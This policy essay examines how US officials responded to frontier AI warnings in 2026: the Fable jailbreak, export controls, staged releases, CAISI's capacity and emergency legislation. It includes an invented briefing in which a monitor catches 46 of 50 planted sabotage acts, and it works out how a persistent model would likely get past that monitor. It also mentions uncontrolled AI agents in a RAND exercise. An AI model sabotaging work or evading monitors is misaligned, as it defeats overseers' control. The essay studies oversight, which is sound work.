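Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable to find several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that when the company later tried the same tasks on other models, many less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code.

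Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but some outsiders agreed. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta and had seen Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. The researchers had asked questions that ordinary defenders would ask. More than 80 security executives and experts signed a letter urging Lutnick to lift the controls.

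The government has said much less about its evidence. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Mythos* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Semafor report that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. Semafor could not find out why they suspected this, and Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access to Mythos with the company.

In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told a House hearing that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. When pressed on whether the export control bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler said Commerce does such work at CAISI, according to S&P Global (2026). Anthropic reports that CAISI tested both Fable's original safeguards and the improved ones, and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, either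 CAISI reached this view after 12 June or the decision was not based on it.

Officials still had reasons to be cautious. A credible company with a large investment in Anthropic had reported a problem, and the NSA was already alarmed about the underlying model. One source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would not have acted if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access. Asking for a short pause would have been reasonable, but 90 minutes is very little time to check a technical finding, especially if officials did not explain it.

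The directive also covered Mythos 5, and a jailbreak of Fable could not justify that. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards by design and was available only to vetted partners, so a way around Fable's safeguards showed little about the risk from Mythos 5. Including it makes more sense if officials were also worried about Anthropic's choice of partners.

### Eighteen days of export controls

Senior Anthropic staff were in Washington by 14 June, but by 16 June the talks had reached an impasse. On 18 June, four members of Congress from both parties sent Lutnick a letter with twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked when officials had first told the company of their concerns, what tests the officials had relied on, whether other public models had the same abilities, and what would persuade the officials to lift the controls.

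Lutnick partly relented on 26 June, 14 days after the directive. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that a new letter let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions. The version with fewer safeguards returned first, but only to government-approved recipients. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

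The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic restored access to Fable the next day. Lutnick wrote that the department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" the model (Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026)).

By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The company promised officials earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, prompt notice of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for government tests. DW reports that Lutnick, in a letter seen by Reuters, tied the lifting of the controls to several commitments by Anthropic.

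Personal relations may have affected the timing. Unnamed sources told Axios that Anthropic and the administration seemed to have trouble understanding each other. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that having co-founder Tom Brown meet Lutnick while Amodei stayed in the background reduced friction. Officials had a reason to favour this explanation, because it put the blame on Anthropic's manner and drew attention away from their own evidence.

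Foreign customers had no part in these talks. The British MP Al Carns said hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using Fable before it went offline. Several French politicians took the episode as proof that Europe needed AI that Washington could not switch off.

Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress warned that the directive could discourage companies from being open with the government. That concern is serious, although the government was reacting to Amazon's report, not to a notice from Anthropic. In the short run, Anthropic promised to share more. It also had strong commercial reasons to settle the dispute, since it was preparing to sell shares to the public (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Even so, a company may become more careful about what it writes down or tells its partners if one reported flaw can get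 its best product pulled from the market.

### OpenAI's staged release

OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, was ready while the controls on Anthropic were still in force. An unnamed source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* said two White House offices had asked OpenAI to release the model first to a small group of partners because of its "Mythos-like" capability. Lutnick also wanted to be sure that all the relevant parts of government had tested and approved it.

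OpenAI complied on 26 June, the same day that Mythos 5 partly returned, and released its model to about 20 partners, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI releases its most powerful AI model to just 20 partners* (2026). OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) confirmed that the company had shown the government its plans and the model's abilities beforehand, and that it was limiting the release at the government's request. The company objected to making this arrangement permanent, saying that it kept the best tools from users, businesses and defenders.

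The flagship version had not crossed the highest threshold for hacking in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. It found flaws in two web browsers but did not turn them into a complete working attack without help. Officials intervened anyway, so a rule requiring notice only at the highest threshold would not have required OpenAI to notify them about a model they wanted to restrict.

CAISI did more testing, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July, a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light". The company made the model generally available on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. A White House official disputed the term "green light", saying "No such permission is required or granted" (Axios' *Scoop* on the release). But at the House hearing later that month, Kessler said companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our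 disposal" to limit models if they did not follow the process in the June order.

OpenAI's staged release disrupted customers much less than Anthropic's withdrawal did, since no customer lost a model already in use. But Axios did not report what the additional tests found, so outsiders can't tell whether the 13 days made the model safer.

### How long each response took

| From | To | Time | Basis for the dates |
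|---|---|---|---|
| First report of Anthropic's warnings, 29 March | Limited release of Mythos Preview, 7 April | 9 days | Press report; company announcement |
| Limited release, 7 April | Treasury meeting with bank chiefs, 7 April | Same day | Hassett confirmed the meeting; unnamed sources gave the day |
| Limited release, 7 April | Executive order, 2 June | 56 days | Published order |
| Limited release, 7 April | Full access for CISA, second week of June | About 9 weeks | Unnamed official |
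| Amazon's call to Bessent, 11 June | Export controls, 12 June | 1 day | Unnamed sources for the call; Anthropic for the controls |
| Export controls, 12 June | Partial return of Mythos 5, 26 June | 14 days | Lutnick's letter and Anthropic |
| Export controls, 12 June | End of controls, 30 June | 18 days | Lutnick and Anthropic |
| Preview of GPT-5.6, 26 June | General release, 9 July | 13 days | OpenAI |
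| Executive order, 2 June | Completion of the review framework, by 1 August | Up to 60 days | Unnamed White House official |

The administration moved fastest when a few senior officials could act alone. Bessent and Powell could invite the bankers themselves, and Lutnick could sign the directive without the review by other departments that an export licence normally involves, as Kessler told the House hearing. Steps that needed several offices to agree took much longer, and political infighting delayed the order by weeks. The review framework was finished about 116 days after the limited release of Mythos.

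Because of that delay, the deadline for the framework was still 53 days away when Anthropic launched Fable. Officials later complained that Anthropic had failed to "honor" the June order, but they had not yet finished the procedure the company was supposed to follow.

Months of briefings and weeks of testing did not prevent the June withdrawal. The tests had looked for a universal jailbreak, but officials then reacted to what Anthropic considered a narrow one. Officials and Anthropic had no agreed standard for how serious a jailbreak must be before a model is withdrawn. After the controls ended, Anthropic proposed scoring jailbreaks on four points: how much ability they add beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they allow, how easily someone could use them in a real attack, and how easy they are to discover.

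If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's finding would score very low on the first point. Officials shouldn't simply adopt a scale written by the companies it would be used to judge, but a scale in June would have given the two sides something specific to argue about.

Amazon's warning also reached the government largely because Jassy happened to have a call with the White House. It went to the Treasury and then to Commerce, whose secretary signed the controls. CAISI, the office best placed to judge a jailbreak, does not appear in the accounts of those two days by Axios or by Herrera and Nolan.

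## Whether officials could understand a technical briefing

Scott Bessent and Howard Lutnick, who handled Amazon's warning about Fable, had both made their careers in finance. Most senior officials who receive a warning about a model will understand AI about as well as they did. They need to know what the model can do rather than how it works, along with how the developer found this out, how wrong the developer might be, and what will happen by what date if the government does nothing.

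Officials rarely get technical briefings now. An Institute for Progress paper on CAISI's budget, written after the release of Mythos, describes briefings to policymakers as infrequent, because the government has too few experts to give them, and "high-level and sanitized" when they do happen. One unanswered question, according to the paper, is whether AI systems already running on the government's classified networks have flaws that an attacker could exploit, because nobody in government has the resources to find out.

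### What a briefing needs to contain

A useful briefing on a threshold crossing would cover six things:

- The finding, described as work the model can do and compared with what people or earlier models can do. A benchmark score means nothing to someone who has never seen the benchmark.
- The test behind it, including how much the developer spent on it. Britain's AI Security Institute argued in July that cheap tests can make a model look less capable than it is, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).
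- The developer's confidence, given as a range, with separate ranges for the ability and for its consequences.
- How soon rivals will match it. The AI Security Institute found that recent open-weight models did about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months, so a briefing based on last year's gap would promise officials two or three months that they don't have.
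- The state of the safeguards, including the ones that don't work yet.
- The choices open to the government, with the date by which each one expires.

A developer could leave out whichever of these is most awkward. Khan makes this complaint about the public reports in OpenAI's blueprint, which the company would write and redact itself, on grounds "broad enough to absorb almost anything". Khan proposes a fixed set of fields, a schedule, a confidential, unredacted version, and someone to settle disputes about what a company has withheld. These measures would also work for briefings.

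### A sample, and how to misread it

The company, the model and all the figures in this sample are invented.

> To CAISI and the National Security Council, 2 March
>
> On 20 February we finished training a model that can do about 70% of our research work, measured by the hours our staff used to spend on it. Last year's best model could do 40%. We have not released the new one. We gave it 200 tasks from last quarter's work, and researchers graded the results without knowing whether a person or the model had produced them. None of the tasks would take a person more than a week, and we have no good test of longer projects. The true share is probably between 55% and 80%. We are much less sure about our overall progress, which we think is 1.8 times as fast as a year ago but could be anywhere from 1.2 to 3 times. Another American company will probably match this model in three to six months. Our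 automatic monitor caught 46 of 50 acts of sabotage that we planted in the model's work. We could not stop a determined foreign intelligence service from stealing the model. On 16 March we plan to let it start training runs without human approval. Before then you could ask us to wait while CAISI tests it, send staff to observe, or let us go ahead. We start training its successor on 1 May, and a delay after that will set us back much more.

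A careful reader with no background in AI could still go wrong in several places.

| What the company wrote | Likely mistake | Better reading |
|---|---|---|
| It has not released the model | Nothing can happen yet | The riskiest use is inside the company and starts in two weeks |
| The model can do 70% of research work | Research is more than three times as fast | Progress is perhaps 1.8 times as fast |
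| Progress is 1.2 to 3 times as fast | The company doesn't know, so there is nothing to act on | Even the low estimate is an acceleration |
| The monitor caught 46 of 50 | 92% is a good mark | A model that keeps trying will probably get through |
| Rivals are three to six months behind | The government has until summer | The first choice expires on 16 March |

The 70% figure is the hardest to interpret. If AI does a share f of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old speed, the work can go at most 1/(1 − f) times as fast. That limit is 2 times at 50%, 3.3 at 70%, 10 at 90%, and 100 at 99%. Actual progress is slower than the limit because experiments also need computing power. An official who watched the share rise from 50% to 70% and then to 90% would see two equal steps, even though the second raises the limit far more.

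The monitor is also less reliable than it looks from its record. If it has a 92% chance of catching each attempt, and the attempts are independent, a model that tries ten times has a 57% chance of getting at least one past it (1 − 0.92¹⁰). Real sabotage may be harder to spot than the acts the company planted.

Officials who misunderstand a briefing could panic. IFP reports that on one open problem in AI safety, Anthropic's models achieved a 97% improvement, compared with 23% for two human researchers given a similar amount of time. An official who heard only those percentages might conclude that AI had become four times as good as people at research, but the comparison involved one problem and two people. IFP also points out that fully automating research might only maintain the current rate of progress, and that gains in mathematics and other fields with checkable answers might not carry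 over to messier work.

Officials should be most sceptical of the list of choices, because the company wrote it. The sample doesn't mention asking rival developers to run the same test, or postponing the successor until the company can protect the model from theft. Khan argues that policymakers need to be able to develop their own policies, or they will merely ratify what companies propose. The government needs someone who can add a fourth option to the list before 16 March.

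### Who could check it

In the United States, understanding a technical briefing would fall mainly to CAISI, now officially named the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). IFP estimates that a technical specialist costs the government about $350,000 a year in salary and overheads, so CAISI's whole budget would pay for about 28 specialists.

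| | CAISI | UK AI Security Institute | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | $10 million | About $80 million | No directly comparable figure |
| Staff | Money for about 28 specialists | More than 100 technical staff | More than 125 in 2025, including lawyers and economists |
| Access to models | By agreement | By agreement | Can demand it under the AI Act |

Until recently, a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over the 2025 and 2026 fiscal years, raised CAISI's budget to about $15 million. Members of Congress who wrote in support of more funding noted that CAISI's own $10 million came out of $55 million for AI work at its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which received $1.85 billion in all (*House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026)).

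IFP wants at least $84 million a year and 184 staff. Its published assumptions put the cost of staff at $350,000 each, or $64 million in total. Adding 10% for other overheads makes $71 million, and adding 10% of that for contractors and 8% for computing power brings the total to about $84 million.

That leaves about $5.7 million for computing power, which looks low. Testers have to try many ways of prompting and equipping a model to find out what it can do, and the British institute warns that the most informative tests may be expensive. A developer with a far larger budget for tests could find abilities CAISI missed, and officials might wrongly take CAISI's result as proof that the developer was wrong. IFP calls its figure a minimum and expects managing a response to automated AI research to take substantially more.

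Hardly anyone in Washington defends the present budget of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told a House hearing that it "can certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop (2026)). The administration's request for the 2027 fiscal year, prepared before Mythos, was $27 million, close to IFP's estimate for a centre that could run only basic evaluations. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to put CAISI into law, thinks it needs nearly $100 million, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. In November ABC News still reported a budget of $10 million.

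More money wouldn't quickly bring in experts once a warning had arrived. The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) finds that even the government's expedited hiring routes routinely take three to six months. An expert the government decided to hire on the day of the warning would probably start after Anthropic's 14-day wait had ended, and even after the 90-day wait Amodei has proposed.

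Security clearances add to the delay and keep out foreign experts. Khan thinks clearances and rules on sharing classified data may be a bigger obstacle than collecting the intelligence. In the sample, the person best able to judge the monitor might lack clearance to read what the government knows about foreign attempts to steal models.

IFP considers CAISI's independence more important than its size. Besides the direct line to a senior official, it wants CAISI to place staff inside frontier developers, where they could learn about research projects, internal models and attitudes to risk. Staff who had spent months at the company in the sample would already know whether its researchers trusted the 70% figure. They might also adopt the company's views or hope to work there, so CAISI would need to rotate them.

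The direct line may come in a form that IFP did not ask for. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report by The Information that three senior CAISI officials will move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. About six months earlier, Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage the centre. ABC News, citing two former officials, reports that the centre's staff informally report to a White House office. Supporters think this could bring the centre prominence and money, while critics fear that the White House could alter or mute its findings to please the industry.

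Both could prove right. A finding would reach the president's advisers faster, but a centre this small can't easily spare three senior people. The centre has also had no permanent head since its last director resigned after a few months, and his predecessor lasted only days. Because the centre no longer publishes its research, outsiders would struggle to tell whether anyone had softened a result.

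Britain shows that a government can build this kind of expertise. Its institute has tested more than 30 advanced models and signed access agreements with the major developers, according to DSIT (2026), the government department that runs it. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit it with attracting leading technical staff for less than companies pay. A minister told the House of Lords in June that it was one of a handful of organisations with access to Mythos and Fable before their release (Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).

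But Britain can't compel a company to hand over a model. In September the White House asked developers to withhold new models from the British institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that the institute regained access only after 17 days. If the company in the sample had sent its briefing to London during those 17 days, the 16 March deadline could have passed before British experts saw the model.

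Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself and demand access to it. But staff at the Commission's AI Office also have to write guidance, enforce the Act and promote the use of AI, and in 2025 the Office was seeking about €9 million of outside technical help on safety. How well the Commission can use its right of access will depend on the testers it can hire or contract.

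### Why officials may not believe it

An official who understands a briefing may still think the company is exaggerating. Developers sell capable models, so a warning that a model is dangerously capable can also serve as advertising. Some developers also lobby for regulation that smaller competitors would find harder to meet. In October 2025, David Sacks, then advising the White House on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to capture regulators. The unnamed official who complained of "fear tactics" after the Mythos briefings and Senator Moreno, who called Amodei's comments "panic-inducing", had the same suspicion.

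This evidence is anecdotal and comes from people who had political reasons to criticise Anthropic. Other officials were persuaded by their briefings. Vice President Vance, for example, reportedly grew more worried after one on Mythos. A survey of the officials who receive such briefings would be more informative than a few quotations.

Officials can reasonably discount a developer's warning somewhat. Suppose one new model in ten is dangerous in some particular way, and a developer warns about 90% of the dangerous ones and, out of caution or for publicity, 30% of the harmless ones. By Bayes' rule, a warning raises the chance of danger from 10% to only 25%. If government testers then also get a positive result, on a test that is positive for 80% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones, the chance rises to 73%.

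With these invented numbers, officials would be right to doubt the warning, but a 25% chance of serious danger easily justifies a test. The test would be less useful if the testers were not independent. If officials suspected that the White House or the company had influenced the result, they would have to discount it too, and their estimate of the danger might end up not much above 25%.

Officials without a good tester can look at whether the company gives up revenue by acting on its warning. Postponing a profitable release is some evidence that a developer believes its own briefing. The evidence is weaker when a developer announces an alarming ability and starts selling it the same week. This is a rough guide at best, because a delay can also have commercial reasons, such as a shortage of computing power.

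### The warnings about COVID-19

In early 2020, governments received a warning, were slow to believe it, and then underestimated how quickly the danger would grow. A better briefing would help more with some of these failures than with others.

Nearly every government had received the warning by 30 January 2020, when the World Health Organization declared the coronavirus outbreak an international emergency. The day before, Peter Navarro, a trade adviser to President Trump, had written a memo warning that a pandemic could kill as many as half a million Americans. Navarro was a well-known critic of China and wanted to stop travel from there. A senior official who had received the memo later told Axios that it had seemed alarmist, presented an artificially narrow set of options, and looked like a way to promote Navarro's views on China. An official could easily have the same reaction to a briefing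 from an AI company that wants regulation.

Believing that COVID-19 was dangerous wasn't enough. On 7 February 2020, Trump told the journalist Bob Woodward that the virus was deadlier than flu. On 26 February he said publicly that the country's 15 cases, a count that excluded people brought home from abroad, would soon be close to zero. By 27 March the United States had confirmed more than 100,000 cases. Wider testing accounted for part of the increase, but 15 cases that double every three days become more than 15,000 in a month.

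Experts also misjudged how fast cases were growing. On 16 March, the British government's scientific advisers thought cases might be doubling every five to six days. A week later, they estimated that the number of intensive care patients was doubling every three to four days. Over two weeks, the slower rate produces about sixfold growth and the faster rate about 16-fold, so a plan based on the first estimate would have been far too small.

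Simple explanations can help officials understand exponential growth. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) found that Americans tended to imagine the virus spreading in a straight line. Pointing out the mistake improved their estimates and made them more willing to support distancing. A developer could similarly help officials by giving projections for particular dates. If the length of task a model can handle doubles every four months, it grows 2.8 times in six months. At 1.8 times that pace, as in the sample, it grows 6.5 times. Most officials will find those two numbers easier to use than a rate.

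The comparison with AI fails in some important ways. Governments could check the warnings about the virus against hospital records, foreign case counts and a genome that Chinese scientists published in January, whereas the company that made an internal model holds almost all the evidence about it. Epidemiologists also had a well-tested theory of how infections spread, but nobody has such a theory for AI research. An official who had learned from 2020 to expect exponential growth might overreact to a trend that was about to flatten.

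AI should be easier to handle than a virus in one respect, because a training run starts only when a company decides to start it, so officials know whom to ask to wait. They lose that advantage if someone steals the model or it escapes.

### Preparing officials before a crisis

The best reason for optimism is that officials can do most of their learning before a model crosses a threshold. If developers sent the same six items every month, in the same order, officials would learn what was normal and notice when something changed. They would also learn which companies' forecasts had been accurate, which is a much better basis for trust than reputation. The first few briefings might go badly, but a misunderstanding at that stage would do little harm.

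Common tests would make the briefings easier to compare. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, several other national institutes and independent evaluators, including some in the United States, already use Inspect, the British institute's open-source testing software. If a developer ran its tests in Inspect and shared the files, government staff could repeat the tests instead of reconstructing them from a description.

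Governments can also borrow experts. In December 2025 CAISI invited specialists to join it as employees, guest researchers or partners from non-profit groups, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST’s CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities*. Other agencies, universities and state governments can lend it staff, though IFP considers such loans a stopgap. The Institute for Law & AI notes that outside consultants are not allowed to do work that regular employees already do, which could prevent a borrowed expert from helping with an ordinary evaluation. A reserve of experts who already had clearances and contracts would avoid the three-to-six-month wait. Developers' researchers would be among the most useful members, but they shouldn't judge models made by their employers or their employers' rivals.

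AI could help officials understand a briefing. A good model can explain unfamiliar terms, redo a calculation with different assumptions and list the questions a company has left unanswered. Officials already use such tools for routine work. In the latest staff survey at DSIT, 57% said AI tools saved them an hour or more a week, compared with 27% across the British civil service. Judging a claim about automated research is very different from saving time on routine work, but an official with a good model could probably have spotted most of the mistakes in the table above.

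Officials would be unwise to rely on an AI model from the company that sent the briefing to help them understand it, and a classified briefing would need a model that runs on a secure network. Agencies should therefore choose and approve their tools in advance. Even then, the tool would be working from what the company had written. It could help officials see that results on 200 short tasks are weak evidence of how the model described in the briefing would perform on long projects, but someone would still have to visit the company to find out whether it had chosen those tasks because that model did well on them.

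## What officials could do within weeks

Officials who understand and believe a warning still need a useful way to respond. Responses can take anywhere from hours to more than a year, and the quick ones mostly depend on powers, lists or drafts that somebody prepared earlier.

### From hours to months

| Response | Likely time | Real cases | What made it possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricting access to a released model | Hours | Anthropic switched off two models within five hours of the Commerce Department's letter of 12 June 2026 | Existing export controls, and a company that obeyed |
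| Warning infrastructure operators | Hours to weeks | The Treasury warned five large banks on the day of Mythos's limited release; California's bulletin came 21 days later | Knowing whom to call |
| Giving defenders the model | Days to months | Anthropic's partners had Mythos at once; CISA waited about nine weeks for full access | A list of trusted recipients |
| Agreeing a slowdown with companies | Days for one release, unknown for development | OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to selected partners for 13 days | One company with a reason to cooperate |
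| Passing a law | Weeks after a disaster, otherwise months or years | Congress passed the 2008 bank rescue 18 days after Lehman Brothers failed | A proposal that already existed |

Restricting access is fastest because the developer controls the servers. But the June directive was aimed at access by foreigners, so the same tool would work poorly for an internal model that was speeding up research. It could stop foreign employees from using the model, but not American employees.

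Warnings work best when they include a simple instruction. On 13 December 2020, the day the SolarWinds hack became public, CISA ordered federal civilian agencies to disconnect the compromised software and report by noon the next day that they had done so. CISA already had the legal power to give that order. A warning that a model can find flaws in most software is harder to act on, because a power company can't disconnect most of its software.

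No group of competing AI developers has yet slowed development together. OpenAI's 13 days affected only who could use a finished model. In biology, leading scientists called in July 1974 for a voluntary pause on some gene-splicing experiments, and the pause lasted until a conference at Asilomar, California, the following February. In *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, gabsherm argues that AI researchers would find such cooperation harder because their employers are competing for enormous profits.

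The same essay shows how much fast legislation depends on earlier drafts. The 2008 bank rescue grew out of a three-page Treasury proposal from months before the crisis. Congress turned surveillance proposals that had lacked political support into the PATRIOT Act within weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001. The law on reporting cyberattacks took until March 2022, about 15 months after the SolarWinds hack came to light, even though a commission had published more than 80 recommendations beforehand.

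All three laws followed visible disasters. A threshold notification would come before any disaster, so Congress would probably move more slowly. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* describes the FRONTIER Act's seven-week progress from discussion draft to introduced bill as fast, but more than four months later the bill still wasn't law.

How useful a few weeks would be depends on the danger. They would help a lot against hacking, since defenders could use the model to find flaws and patch the most important ones. For biological weapons, officials could restrict the model quickly, but better DNA screening or new vaccines would take much longer. For AI research automation, the most direct response is for the company to use the model less, or to use it more carefully. A company that agreed could do this the same day, but if it refused, officials would have no power clearly designed to make it comply.

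### What was missing in 2024

In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) used three hypothetical emergencies to examine whether the US government would detect the threat, whether the news would reach senior officials, and whether those officials could respond.

In the scenario closest to a threshold notification, a company's previous model made its research two to three times as fast, and early estimates for the new model are ten times. Worried employees don't know whom in government to tell. The company's leaders refuse to slow down because a less careful rival might overtake them, and within days or months nobody follows the experiments well enough to keep control. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before, which very roughly places Anthropic near the start of this scenario.

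In another scenario, a foreign state steals a similar model with an insider's help, just as the developer plans to pause. In the third, a company publishes a model's weights, and within months somebody finds a cheap way to bypass the safeguards that stopped it from helping to make biological weapons. Wasil and colleagues focus almost entirely on prevention in these two scenarios, because nobody can recall weights once others have copied them.

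For the runaway research project, they say that in the first 48 hours the government should stop further development of the model, secure its weights, and bring AI experts together with national security experts. After that, they expect the government to nationalise the most dangerous work and seek an agreement with China. This is a huge step to take based on one company's test results, and they present it as speculation about what a president might do.

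Some of their recommendations have since made progress.

| Recommended in 2024 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Regular government interviews with developers' staff | No known programme |
| A hotline staffed by AI security experts | Still missing |
| Government auditors inside companies | METR has worked inside Anthropic by invitation; the government has no equivalent |
| An AI emergency preparedness office | Still missing; the Treasury's clearinghouse handles software flaws |
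| Response plans with agreed triggers | A classified threshold for hacking ability; no public plan for what follows |
| Clear responsibilities for each agency | The NSA judges hacking ability; no agency clearly leads on AI research automation |
| Regular emergency drills | Research groups run exercises; no known programme of federal drills |

Detection has improved for hacking, but federal reporting requirements have weakened. Wasil and colleagues wrote when President Biden's order still required developers to report the results of formal safety tests, and they worried that a developer who noticed a dangerous ability outside those tests would not have to tell anyone. President Trump has since revoked the order, and no general federal rule now requires developers to report even the formal results. The state laws fill only part of the gap.

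They also expected warnings to get stuck with junior staff, or to reach a senior official who did not see why faster AI research was a security problem. In June 2026, however, Amazon's finding reached a cabinet secretary within hours, apparently with little input from the office best able to judge it. An emergency plan therefore has to get warnings to both technical experts and senior officials.

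### What officials did in crisis exercises

RAND, a research organisation that advises the US government, has tested how people might handle such crises. Girven, who works on the exercises, says his team ran 52 sessions in about a year, using nine scenarios. In a typical session, 10 to 16 people play the president's senior security advisers for two hours. They receive bad news, discuss what to recommend, and then receive worse news.

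*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes the exercise that most resembles a threshold notification. Players first learned that China was starting a $200 billion programme to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) within 12 months. AGI is roughly AI that can match people at any intellectual task. Then a leading American company told the government that it had crossed a performance threshold it considered AGI, and asked for direct support.

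Players had to judge whether these technical claims were true, and their estimates of how much time they had depended on what they thought AGI was. Those most worried about China wanted to hold back its progress or speed up American work, while those most worried about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with Beijing. A developer that reported crossing a threshold in the hope of slowing AI development could therefore find that officials wanted to speed it up.

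In another exercise, run four times in 2025, players responded to a fictional cyberattack through robots, vehicles and infrastructure that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the game, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control were responsible and were spreading around the world. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) found in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* that players got stuck on who was responsible. They wanted to prepare for conflict near Taiwan if it was China, but wanted China's help in locking down networks if it was an AI agent, and they could hardly do both.

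Players found some steps that made sense no matter who was responsible, such as protecting critical infrastructure and military communications and isolating data centres that might be compromised. But they didn't know which systems were most vulnerable, whether the government could shut those down without shutting down everything else, or how a shutdown would affect the economy. They wanted a response plan and did not think the United States had one.

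European officials had similar trouble in the exercises described in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). In each of Germany, the Netherlands and France, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional model, FlowGPT, for large-scale cyberattacks, and the players' government had publicly backed its developer. Without an agreed threshold for a national crisis, the officials spent time debating whether they were in one. They also had to rely on the developer's assessment of its own model. Then a rival released an equally capable open-weight model, and any leverage they had over the first developer no longer mattered.

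*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises with 119 participants, who faced a pandemic caused by the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. Players debated whether to restrict AI models or go after the people trying to make weapons. They most wanted better biological surveillance and early warning, which would also help against natural outbreaks.

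These exercises are better evidence of what officials lack than of what they would choose. RAND wrote the scenarios, nobody's career was at stake, and many players were not officials. In the four runs of the cyberattack exercise, only 17 of the 50 participants were current or former government principals or staff. Still, players in several countries could not check technical claims for themselves and had no agreed plan, and the US government had the same two problems in June.

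### The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model if any of these posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The order could be narrow, such as banning one use or requiring a particular safeguard.

The process would have two stages:

1. The Secretary issues a provisional order based on a preliminary judgement. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent. The order lasts up to 45 days.
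2. The Secretary can replace it with a final order, which requires a written finding and lasts up to 90 days. Each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at that time.

The developer could ask for a hearing within ten days of receiving a provisional order, and the Secretary would have 30 days to decide. The government would have to show its evidence and prove its case. Congress would get a copy of every order within three days. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan, violations could cost up to $10 million a day, and deliberate ones would be crimes.

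This would be much better than what happened in June, when Anthropic received a letter that gave no details of the concern. The bill also covers internal use, which export controls barely touch. But a developer would have little protection in the first few weeks. Except for constitutional claims, courts could not review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one. The June controls lasted 18 days, so a similar shutdown under this bill could end before a judge reviewed it.

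The power might also not cover the models it is meant for. It applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish has written that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer. Faster AI research alone would not justify an order. The Secretary would have to show how it could lead to mass casualties or enormous damage, and that link is plausible but hard to prove in advance.

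The bill would make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This should discourage officials from stretching other laws. They might still avoid the limit by giving a different reason, such as foreign military intelligence, which Lutnick partly relied on in his June letter. The Secretary would also need expert advice within days, but the bill does little to set up the office responsible for that advice, according to *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*.

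### Thirteen days or several years

One view among people who want to slow AI at its most dangerous stage is that the big decisions will resemble the Cuban missile crisis more than a treaty negotiation. A president becomes alarmed about superintelligence, summons the heads of the AI companies, and has to improvise for two to four weeks. The result is an interim deal lasting about three months, in which:

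- American developers sign a charter promising not to let AI improve itself without limits, and agree to check on one another;
- officials closely watch the few data centres large enough for such training;
- the United States brings China into the deal before giving up much of its lead;
- spies, satellites and inspectors do most of the checking, because nobody has time to learn to trust new technical tools.

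Governments would use the three months to negotiate a more durable arrangement, with much more money and many more people. On this view, specialists should now work on what officials could use on the first day and leave the most elaborate verification technology until later.

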